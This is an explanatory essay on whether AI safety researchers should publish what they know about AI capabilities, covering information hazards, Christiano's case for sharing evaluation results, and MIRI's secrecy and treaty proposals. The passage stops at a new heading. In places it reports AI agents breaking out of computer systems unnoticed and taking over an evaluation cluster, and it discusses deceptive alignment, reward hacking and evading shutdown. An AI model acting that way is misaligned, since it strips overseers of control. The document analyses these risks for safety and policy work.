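# Should AI safety researchers share what they know about how advanced AI will develop?

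## What is being shared, and why sharing it is disputed

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) learn how these systems work, what they can do and how they are likely to improve. Governments, companies and other researchers could use that knowledge to prepare, but developers could use some of it to build the systems faster. AI safety researchers have disagreed since the late 2010s about how much of this knowledge to make public.

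The danger they have in mind is existential risk, or x-risk. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) uses the term for something that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. For AI, the most commonly discussed scenario is loss of control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international expert assessment, a system would need to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how fast AI should advance, assumes that this danger rises with capability, because stronger models more often develop aims that nobody meant them to have and find it easier to evade human control. Experts disagree widely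 about how likely this is. Many quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply, while safety research is meant to make them controllable, well-intentioned or less dangerous. The two compete for the same chips and electricity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI development and assumes that a company going at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that the two kinds of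 research differ in what a researcher has to prove. A success rate of 99.9 percent may be excellent for a capability researcher, who has to show that a system can do something. But the remaining 0.1 percent is what matters for a safety researcher, who has to show that a system will not do something, even when an adversary tries to make it.

Some work makes a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people preferred. The technique makes a model more likely to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. It also makes the model a much better product.

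### Four kinds of information

"Understanding how AI will develop" can mean at least four things, and an argument for publishing one of them may fail for another.

Measurements show what existing systems can and cannot do. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such studies on biological and chemical weapons, in which researchers often use a harmless substitute task, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical, because work on the real one might violate national security laws or weapons treaties.

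Timing forecasts estimate when future progress will happen or how long it will take. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adopts an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a "takeoff" would take 18 months at full speed. A takeoff is a period of accelerating progress that ends with a model better than human scientists in every domain.

An account of the development pathway describes the technical steps and their order. The takeoff model also includes a pathway, in which AI systems help with AI research, so capability research speeds up as the systems improve and better systems arrive sooner. Someone could accept this pathway and reject the 18 months, or the other way round.

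Technical ideas are those that would improve a system if a developer applied them. For example, DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper showed how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of groups able to develop powerful language models.

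Technical ideas help AI developers most because they are easy to put into practice. Accounts of the pathway to advanced AI probably come next, since developers can use them to decide where to look. Measurements help less directly. They expose weaknesses that developers can then fix, and a surprisingly good result may attract investment. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive contain no method for building it, but a near date may attract money and raise ambitions.

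These kinds of knowledge overlap. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator needs methods for drawing out its best performance, and those methods are themselves technical ideas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of shared research aims, treats some assessment of dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

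### The vocabulary of the dispute

Bostrom's paper gave the debate its main term, "information hazard", which means a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information also does a lot of damage, but he sets it aside.

He sorts these hazards partly by what is shared. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. Using a fission reaction to make a bomb is an idea hazard even without the details, because a well-prepared developer can work them out. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to prompt others to attempt it. An attention hazard can arise even when the material is already public. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, an adversary with countless options learns which one deserves a closer look.

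His category closest to the worry about AI is the development hazard, in which progress in a field produces harmful capabilities even if no particular enemy steals anything. For example, early twentieth-century quantum and particle physics laid the groundwork for nuclear weapons, and many of the physicists involved had entered the profession for the joy of discovery.

Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because information has such large benefits and ignorance has its own dangers, and he does not conclude that people should share less. He adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable, and that secrecy policies have historically served special interests. He also thinks that studying existential risk may do more harm than good, though he would like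 to believe the opposite.

His definition is so wide that it covers a rival job applicant who knows more than you do. Forum writers on AI risk therefore adopted a narrower word, exfohazard, for information that harms others or the world when someone passes it on, whether or not it harms the person who learns it. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the word to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and gives classified military plans and trade secrets as examples. The ending of a novel would not qualify, because a spoiler hurts only the reader who wanted to be surprised.

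A capability externality is the unintended help that safety work gives to capability research. Suppose a researcher wants to make a model more truthful. One way is to make it more accurate, which also makes it better at nearly everything else. Another is to train it to report its uncertainty correctly, which probably adds less to its general ability. Both would raise a score for truthfulness, and the researcher could not tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from a stronger model.

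Differential progress means advancing protective knowledge faster than dangerous knowledge, regardless of the overall speed of progress. *Differential technology development*, a working paper from Oxford, bases the idea on the precedent of low-emission technologies, which societies have deliberately advanced ahead of others. By this standard, a safety paper that also advances AI capabilities can still be worth publishing if it advances protection more. A researcher who thinks time is the scarce resource may disagree.

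The last term, counterfactual effect, is the difference an act makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another group is going to post the same result next month, publishing today makes it available only a month sooner. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* bases a rule on this idea. A researcher who hears a dangerous idea from a colleague may pass it on only if she already knew it or later finds it through her own work, so that confiding in her does not make the idea more likely to spread. The post acknowledges that the rule has a weakness, because once she has heard the idea, she may drift half-consciously towards the research that leads to it and then believe she found it alone.

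### The comparison

Sharing a piece of information lowers existential risk if better preparation removes more risk than faster or wider development adds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* expresses this risk as a hazard rate, the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over twelve months. The chance of avoiding catastrophe that year is then $e^{-0.12}$, or roughly 89 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent.

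As an invented example, suppose that a group publishes what it knows and that better preparation cuts the monthly hazard by a tenth. But the publication also helps developers reach dangerous systems before safety work is ready for them, which raises the hazard by a fifth. Together the changes give a monthly hazard of 0.0108 and a yearly probability of about 12 percent, so publishing has raised the risk. If the tenth and the fifth are swapped, the probability falls to about 10 percent. Whether publishing helps depends on the sizes of the two effects, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that no one has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

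Each side of the comparison has an identifiable mechanism. To prepare, several AI companies have made if-then commitments to take stated precautions when a system reaches a stated capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations. A company that underestimates its own model will take the precautions too late. Withholding information can directly harm preparation. In biology and chemistry, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, legal limits, classified data and information hazards have left a gap in the evidence that adds to the uncertainty about how large the risks are.

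Sharing raises concerns about who develops powerful AI as well as how fast. Wasil and colleagues argue that indiscriminate publication favours incautious groups. Even if nine in ten of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are careful, the other tenth may be the most likely to build and deploy a powerful model, and published methods help them too. The researchers also note that a group can still release withheld work later, but cannot take it back once released.

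The same disclosure can help or harm depending on who learns it and what they would have known anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyzes this for the deliberate misuse of AI research. Its central concept is counterfactual possession, where a would-be attacker gets the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it independently or hearing it from other attackers. Attackers also differ in whether they can absorb and apply what they read. Those who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves.

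Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning applies fairly well to the acceleration of AI, though they do not discuss it. When a safety group publishes a paper on a training trick, the paper speeds up competent developers who are behind the leaders. A leading company that found the same trick last year learns nothing from the paper, and a group without chips or engineers cannot use what it learns.

The test applies to defenders too. Warning them about a danger is redundant if they already knew about it, and otherwise its value depends on whether they can act. Reporting a software flaw usually helps them, because the vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Explaining how to manufacture a novel virus may help them far less, because some viruses have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that disclosing AI research gives defenders less of an advantage than disclosing software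 flaws does. For existential risk, the equivalent question is whether a government or company that learns of a dangerous capability can do anything useful about it.

Researchers often defend publishing a result by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this counterfactual argument and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The two approaches can give opposite answers. If ten groups hold the same result, each can truthfully reason that its own paper changes almost nothing, and all ten will publish something they could have withheld by acting together.

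### How the question arose

For most of the field's history, AI researchers published nearly everything, posting papers on open repositories and often making code and data free to download. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* covered the first doubts about this openness in August 2018. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University called openness a core principle of computer science but said recent events had made him question it. He still favoured publishing harmful findings along with a discussion of remedies, while Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, thought researchers should withhold them in rare cases. Some safety groups began keeping their research private at about this time, including MIRI, which adopted its policy in 2018. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. The leading companies became more private from about 2023. Wasil and colleagues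 cite Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who suggested that year that the industry's culture of open publication might need to end. They also cite a statement by Anthropic that it rarely published capability research because it did not want to speed up progress.

Some researchers would share what they know about AI capabilities widely, because they expect this to do more good by helping people prepare than harm by speeding up AI development. Others would keep ideas private unless there is a good reason to release them. A third group takes a middle position and would decide based on the content and the audience. They might publish a test result but share the method behind it with only a few trusted readers. Sceptics about forecasting doubt that anyone understands the future of AI well enough to plan around it. If they are right, sharing forecasts has little or no benefit.

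The disagreement is largely about facts. One question is how much safety researchers' ideas have sped up AI, because the case for privacy is much weaker if they have hardly done so. Another is whether better understanding has ever changed anyone's plans, since it reduces risk only if people use it to prepare. A third is whether sharing knowledge eases a race between developers or intensifies it. The last is what has resulted from experts engaging with existential risk. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, hoped in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter that over a third of his field would come to work on safety problems, and he saw no way for that to happen while the main discussions stayed inside one small community.

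## The case for sharing what is known about AI capabilities

In July 2023, Paul Christiano argued that publishing what existing AI systems can and cannot do lowers the risk from later ones, even if it also attracts more money to the field. Christiano is a safety researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its ARC Evals team, now the independent organisation METR, tested whether language models could act dangerously on their own. The team asked him to explain publicly why he thought it should share more of its work. He spoke only for himself and warned that he was not offering a complete or convincing argument. He wanted to state his view about as clearly as its opponents had stated theirs, and he thought they had mostly not put theirs in writing.

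The team mainly studied language model agents. These are language models run in a loop with tools and instructions to carry out multi-step tasks. In Auto-GPT, an early example, the user types in a goal, and the model proposes a step, carries it out, reads the result and proposes the next one. Christiano wanted to publish the tasks used to test such agents, the agents' results, and descriptions of what they did well and badly. He would also release design details that slightly improved on the state of the art when these were hard to separate from the results. Readers cannot interpret a low score without knowing how well the testers built the agent. His list did not include methods for training stronger models.

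### How understanding could lower risk

Christiano expected companies that understood their systems better to take better precautions, and he gave security as an example. How much a company should spend on protecting a model from theft depends mostly on what a thief could do with it. Executives who believe that a model can only draft emails will treat its theft as a commercial loss. The case for expensive security becomes much stronger if tests show that the model can break into computer networks, because its theft would then endanger other people.

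Governments also react to what AI systems can do. Christiano expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to be a main driver of policy unless a dramatic accident came first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He thought this evidence would affect policy more than it affected investment or researchers' interest. Some later policies depend on such evidence. Open Philanthropy notes that at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments and a network of government AI safety institutes agreed to share information about capability evaluations. But the foundation thinks evaluations are not on track to fill their role in these plans.

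Even a cautious developer can fail by underestimating a model, for example by wrongly believing that it cannot tell a test from real use or find a way around human control. *Managing risks of our own work* describes how ARC Evals made such a judgement about its own experiments. A person supervised every run and approved the agent's actions while it browsed the web, but sometimes let it take several routine steps without approving each one. An agent that understood its situation might have hidden a harmful action among those steps. The team accepted this risk because its tests strongly indicated that the agents were not capable enough to do so, but added that this might change as models improved. Raj (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that more capable agents at OpenAI have since penetrated outside computer systems without the company's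 researchers knowing.

Christiano's last channel is opinion within the field. How seriously AI companies take a danger depends partly on how seriously other researchers take it, and clear evidence makes a reckless position harder to defend. A manager can more easily skip a precaution because "models can't do real research" when nobody has tested that claim. Progress in mathematics may have provided such a test in October 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that AI had driven more progress in mathematics that month than there had been in the previous decade. He said that many people found this extremely alarming, and asked what would happen if machine learning research, which resembles mathematics, sped up in the same way.

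Christiano expected these benefits to be especially large over the next few years, when he thought most of the risk would come from humanity being taken by surprise. Later, dangerous capabilities would probably become more obvious anyway. He also thought people with very different views of AI should value the information. For instance, developers in Eliezer Yudkowsky's accounts of how AI goes wrong often wildly underestimate their models. Christiano still expected Yudkowsky to oppose publication.

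He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent". He gave no calculation, and said the effect was hard to quantify because increases in understanding are hard to measure. He was estimating the effect of a much better understanding across society, so a single published evaluation would achieve only a small part of that effect.

### Why the cost in speed may be small

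Christiano accepted that sharing information about capabilities can speed up AI development by attracting investment and showing researchers what to fix. But he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms.

One reason to share evaluation results is that the people building the systems would learn little from them. These developers work with language models every day and already have a strong sense of what the models can do. Officials and scientists in other fields do not, so they learn the most from a written report. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point, that publication matters less when its readers would have had the knowledge anyway, though here those readers are the developers, whom Christiano would rather not help.

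Extra enthusiasm for AI also has diminishing returns. In 2023, some people were already scaling AI up as fast as they could and were running short of computing power, money and trained scientists. A newly excited investor would have had to compete with them for the same chips and staff. Christiano thought policy was more sensitive, because both governments and companies respond to clarity and consensus.

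He also doubted that any single influence could change the pace of AI very much. Progress depends on talent, hardware, funding, commercial demand and the quality of research ideas, among other things. Together, the causes blamed by people with the most extreme concerns about acceleration seemed to explain far more than 100 percent of the variation in its pace. Recent progress had come mainly from larger models and general gains in efficiency, and neither required a detailed picture of what the models were good at. He doubted that even a useful trick such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, depended on any one source, since people had discovered it independently several times.

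Sharing does have some downside, however. ARC Evals reports that a description of its evaluations in GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model's risks, inspired Auto-GPT's author. The team thinks someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, because the developers of LangChain, another tool for building agents, had started independently before the team published. If that is right, the description made Auto-GPT appear a little earlier. Christiano added that both tools had become popular before they worked well in practice.

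Publishing scores could also encourage companies to compete for the highest score. ARC Evals made this harder by reporting how many of its agents had completed each task without making it easy to compare models.

Christiano's estimate that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harms is based on two guesses, and errors in them multiply. If he overestimated the benefits by a factor of 2.5 and underestimated the harms by the same factor, a ratio of 5 would become 5 divided by 6.25, or 0.8, and sharing would do more harm than good. For a ratio of 10, errors of slightly more than a factor of three in each guess would be enough. Errors of that size are quite possible for quantities that nobody has measured.

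### The overhang arithmetic

Christiano's remaining reason concerns an overhang, meaning inexpensive improvements that developers have not yet made and could later make suddenly. In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, and agents mattered a lot for overall performance, a small additional investment could later produce a large jump. Working on agents earlier would leave fewer easy improvements for later.

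Computing hardware is a simpler example. If AI companies buy all the available chips today, they can train bigger models next year. The next increase in model size has to wait until the manufacturer TSMC makes more chips, and the one after that until new factories are built.

For agents, Christiano guessed that speeding AI progress up by one day in 2023 would give back half a day later. He also thought that a later day was worth about twice as much for technical safety work, since researchers would be able to study failures in systems that resembled the dangerous ones, and many more people would be working on them. Let $r$ be the number of days regained later for each day lost now, and $v$ the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net gain from one day of acceleration, measured in present days, is

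$$rv - 1.$$

With his figures this is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 = 0$, so the trade breaks even. But he was sympathetic to any value of $r$ from 0 to 0.9, and the answer changes a great deal over that range:

| Days regained later ($r$) | Net gain if a later day is worth 2 | Net gain if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Across his range, the effect of a day of acceleration runs from the loss of a full day to a gain worth most of a day. The column that values a later day at 4 reflects his view of policy. He thought that an extra day for policy work in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times. If a later day is worth 4, the trade breaks even at $r = 0.25$, but if no time comes back, the value of later time makes no difference.

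The value of $r$ cannot be high for every kind of progress. Speeding everything up by one day brings advanced AI one day closer, with no later slowdown to offset it, so the average $r$ must be zero. Christiano therefore expected $r$ to be above zero in neglected areas, where investment can easily grow later, and below zero in heavily funded ones. He thought it was probably above zero for software and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. His half-day estimate applies to an area with little investment, and it should fall as investment grows.

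Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI #23* (August 2023) that the supply of resources is not fixed. If companies use up the available chips sooner, manufacturers have a reason to make more and better ones sooner, so some of the time Christiano expected to regain could disappear. Experience has a similar effect, because developers who build agents today will know how to get more out of the next model. Christiano had heard the argument that acceleration creates momentum and thought the previous ten years of AI were strong evidence against it, but he admitted that the issue was not completely straightforward.

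He did not think faster AI progress was generally better. He believed the risk would have been lower if humanity had somehow trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, with a larger research community and more computers, though worse ones. Further progress would then have been harder to make and easier to regulate, because scaling up spending would have become prohibitively difficult. By 2023 he thought acceleration was harmful on balance, since society was investing much more in understanding and adapting to the AI it already had, and every extra year allowed more of this.

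The case for sharing can succeed without the overhang argument, which only reduces or eliminates the time lost to acceleration. Even if none of that time is regained, the better precautions and policies that follow a report may outweigh the loss of a day.

### Language model agents as a safer route

Christiano had another reason not to worry much about improving agents. He thought that they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI.

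A developer can make a system more capable by training a larger model to produce good results through whatever internal process works, or by having a smaller model break the task into steps that a person can read. In 2023, an agent like Auto-GPT chose steps that people would rate highly, based on what its model had learned about human judgement, so nobody had to express the goal as a number for the system to maximise. Christiano thought this lowered the danger of reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

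Relying on agents also lets developers reach a given level of ability with a smaller model. Christiano thought this reduced the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while it has other aims. He believed the risk grew with the complexity of the model being trained. Agents' intermediate steps also give people more places to see what the system is doing and to intervene.

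Even so, he would have strongly discouraged anyone from improving agents as a safety project. Capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher would add little. He guessed only tentatively that better agents were good on balance, because they would also attract investment to AI in general.

Someone who rejects this claim can still support sharing measurements. If better agents are dangerous, a report that helps people build them does more harm, which has to be weighed against the gain in understanding. Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 did not depend on agents being safer. Oliver Habryka, who disputed that agents would keep working in such readable steps, still thought sharing capability information was good overall. thezvi only somewhat agreed about agents, because he expected their reasoning to become less human-like and to move inside the model.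 But he mostly agreed that people should share capability information by default, while checking for important exceptions.

The claim that agents are safer than other systems matters more for publishing their designs than for publishing their test scores, because designs help developers more directly. If agents are no safer, a researcher has less reason to release the designs along with the scores.

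### Whether one group should decide alone

Suppose ARC Evals believes that publishing would lower the risk, but most other safety researchers believe it would raise the risk. ARC Evals could be right, but it has a general reason to hesitate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several groups can take a step that affects everyone, the step is taken too often, even if every group wants only the common good.

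In their model, each group estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if its estimate is positive, so the most optimistic group determines whether the step is taken. If publishing a result is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each group has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking the publication for a good idea. The chance that at least one of $N$ groups makes this mistake is roughly $1 - 0.84^N$, which is 50 percent for four groups and 82 percent for ten.

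In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how the hydrogen bomb worked and published it, because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy from proper public scrutiny. Until then, probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

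They propose that groups in this position become less willing to act alone. The groups can discuss their reasons and try to agree, although discussion is difficult when the information may be dangerous. Otherwise, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In a version of the model with four groups, where the true value is as uncertain as the errors in estimating it, each group should act only if its estimate is above 1. If there were only one group, it could act on any estimate above 0.

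The problem can also occur in reverse, when any single member of a group can prevent something good. If only one team has tested a model, it can deprive everyone else of the results by keeping quiet. Christiano similarly thought that trying to limit public understanding of AI could easily have catastrophic consequences, so withholding information was not a safe default.

He agreed that small groups should not act against the consensus about a risk, but said he would not be doing so. He believed that most researchers who think about AI safety supported sharing this kind of information. He thought a majority of effective altruists might too, although he expected them to be among the most sceptical. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk.) He also knew of no clear argument against sharing that addressed considerations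 like his. He would become more doubtful if he learned that most people in some relevant community opposed it.

A survey from that spring, which he did not cite, gives him some indirect support. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded. Among the 38 who answered the question about outside scrutiny, 89.5 percent agreed that companies should publish the results, at least in summary. Among the 37 who answered the equivalent question about internal risk assessments, 86.5 percent agreed.

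Both statements made an exception for results whose publication would create significant risk, but people disagree about whether publication does so. In the same survey, 98 percent supported internal review before publication, and 86 percent thought that companies should avoid releasing powerful models in ways likely to create hype. The experts seem to have wanted openness, but with someone checking first. Schuett and colleagues chose them for their knowledge and availability, so they were not a random sample of the field, and the questions were about companies' duties. The answers are therefore little help in deciding whether an outside evaluator should publish the design of an agent.

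ARC Evals was more cautious than Christiano. Shortly after his essay, it published a report on agents built from GPT-4 and Claude but removed the complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. On average, its staff found his arguments persuasive, though they were less confident than he was. The team's best guess was that fuller publication would lower the risk and that most relevant stakeholders would approve. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, and ARC Evals decided to err on the side of caution while there was no consensus.

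That caution made the report less useful. thezvi complained that it contained far too little detail for readers to know how much to rely on it. Some of the failures it mentioned looked easy to correct, such as agents repeating the same actions in a loop. Readers could not tell whether the models were unable to do the tasks or the testers had put too little work into the agents. If the testers had done too little, the published results might have led people to underestimate the models, which is what Christiano wanted to prevent. He wanted the team to release more, partly to help outsiders who had to judge the models.

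### Where the argument is weakest

Christiano did not say how much each channel would contribute to the fall in risk, or how he reached the ratio of 5 to 10. Circumstances have changed a great deal since 2023, and without these details it is hard to know which part of the estimate to correct.

At that time Christiano expected advanced AI to be fairly distant. Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, gives his estimates as 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. A day of delay "later" could easily have meant a day in the 2030s. By November 2026, BetaKit reports, he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a material risk within six to 18 months. In an interview summarised in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slowed down, an AI system powerful enough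 to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

This makes acceleration look much worse. If the dangerous period has almost arrived, a day now may be worth about as much as a day later. With $v = 1$ and his old guess of half a day regained, each day of acceleration loses half a day overall, and acceleration is a net loss for any $r$ below 1. The value of $r$ has probably fallen too, since automating AI research with agents is no longer neglected and is now a major goal of the leading companies. It could even be negative, as Christiano allowed in 2023. If better agents speed up AI research, a day lost now could lead to more days lost later. With $r = -0.5$ and a later day still worth twice as much, one day of acceleration would lose the equivalent of two days now.

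Christiano himself has become much more worried about speed. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) covers a series of lectures in which he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to do so when it matters most. Raj reports his concern that fully automated AI research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. A detail of agent design that seemed harmless in 2023 might now help automate AI research.

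Some of the benefits may also have shrunk. In 2023, he thought that information about capabilities would drive policy unless there was a major warning, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. Something similar has since happened. In the 2026 lectures, he discusses how agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation. After an event like that, a government needs less persuading that AI can be dangerous, so one more test result may add little.

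But it still needs to know which systems are dangerous and whether a company's precautions are adequate, and people outside the companies still know the least about this. Christiano still calls for transparency, as part of a plan that now also includes slowing down. His original case for publishing test results holds up better than his case for tolerating the acceleration that might come with publishing them. His willingness in 2023 to release details of agent design is the hardest part of his position to defend today.

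## The case for keeping ideas about AI private

Christiano's case for openness rests mainly on measurements of existing systems, while the case for privacy mostly concerns technical ideas. The best-known trial of privacy began in 2018, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its research private.

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

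### MIRI's decision in 2018

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the institute's new policy. MIRI would keep most results private unless staff decided to release a particular one, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the norm in most of science, where researchers publish their results unless they have a reason to withhold them.

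MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and goals. Soares compared this to the history of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not reason coherently about it, but later ones developed concepts that students can now learn. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimisation". It also wanted a new foundation for AI that people could understand and direct more easily than gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through repeated small corrections.

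Soares used two analogies to explain why such work might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for each result, so that users know how large the rounding error could be. It does not make computers faster, and MIRI would want to spread a safety insight of that kind as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself. A safety insight of that kind might help people build AI many years later. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find, so Soares favoured delay, possibly for a very long time.

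He also thought that working in public inhibited his colleagues. They knew that an idea about alignment could lead to one about capabilities, so they tended to avoid ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. At retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The policy let them come up with an idea before judging its safety. The evidence for this benefit is weak, since it comes from the staff's own impressions and MIRI did not compare what the open and closed groups produced.

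The other reasons were practical. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders takes time. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from them. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, but most scientists could reasonably wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. He also expected MIRI to give less help to people working on the same problems elsewhere. He still predicted that MIRI would work significantly faster overall.

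Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outside critics might have found such a flaw sooner. But the failure is poor evidence against secrecy, because nobody ran the same project in public. It doesn't support secrecy either, because outsiders cannot tell whether the private work contained anything that would have helped AI developers.

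Part of MIRI's original argument has also become weaker. Soares acknowledged that the danger from new theory matters less if advanced AI is close, because the theory has little time to influence how people build it. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Someone who expects it sooner than that has little reason to hide a theory that would take a decade to become useful, but may have reason to hide ideas that developers could apply to their current models.

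### From private research to a ban on research

MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research. In its 2024 update, MIRI said that technical work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that politicians and the public had been more receptive to warnings than it had expected. It has published a good deal since then. In December 2025, it posted an analysis suggesting that better algorithms might cut the computing power needed to match an existing model by a factor of as much as 60 each year. In June 2026, it released a paper on detecting hidden AI training from chips' activity data.

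Researchers can keep technical ideas secret and still be open about how fast AI is advancing and how to control it. MIRI wants the public to know that AI is advancing dangerously fast without learning how to make it advance faster.

A voluntary policy of silence restrains only the people who are already worried, whereas MIRI's present proposal would bind everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.) MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a ban on training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, and explains that this would not be enough, since better algorithms let people build a dangerous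 system with less computing power. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, then a year later developers could match a model that had taken $10^{25}$ operations using only about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$, well below the limit.

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research into methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power it needs, but not research into narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. One of its precedents is the "born secret" doctrine of the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, no matter who thinks of it. Article VIII of a separate draft, in *If Anyone Builds It*, would forbid states from sharing banned research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it.

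That second draft also restricts research into forms of AI other than machine learning. MIRI's own failed project looked for an alternative to gradient descent, so an international regulator might have had to monitor or ban it. The boundary is difficult to draw because research into safer foundations for AI is also research into new ways of building it.

Enforcement would be difficult too. *Restricting Dangerous Research* recounts how American controls on encryption became hard to enforce in the early 1990s. Opponents printed encryption algorithms in books and on t-shirts, and Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program on the internet. Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and inspect more easily than ideas. MIRI's plan relies mainly on controlling these chips. But as algorithms improve and training needs fewer chips, controlling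 AI becomes more like controlling encryption.

The treaty would also keep some measurements private. An international body would test new models and could share summaries of the results. Its head would release the details only if this seemed necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Christiano wanted to publish such details.

### Leake's argument for near-total silence

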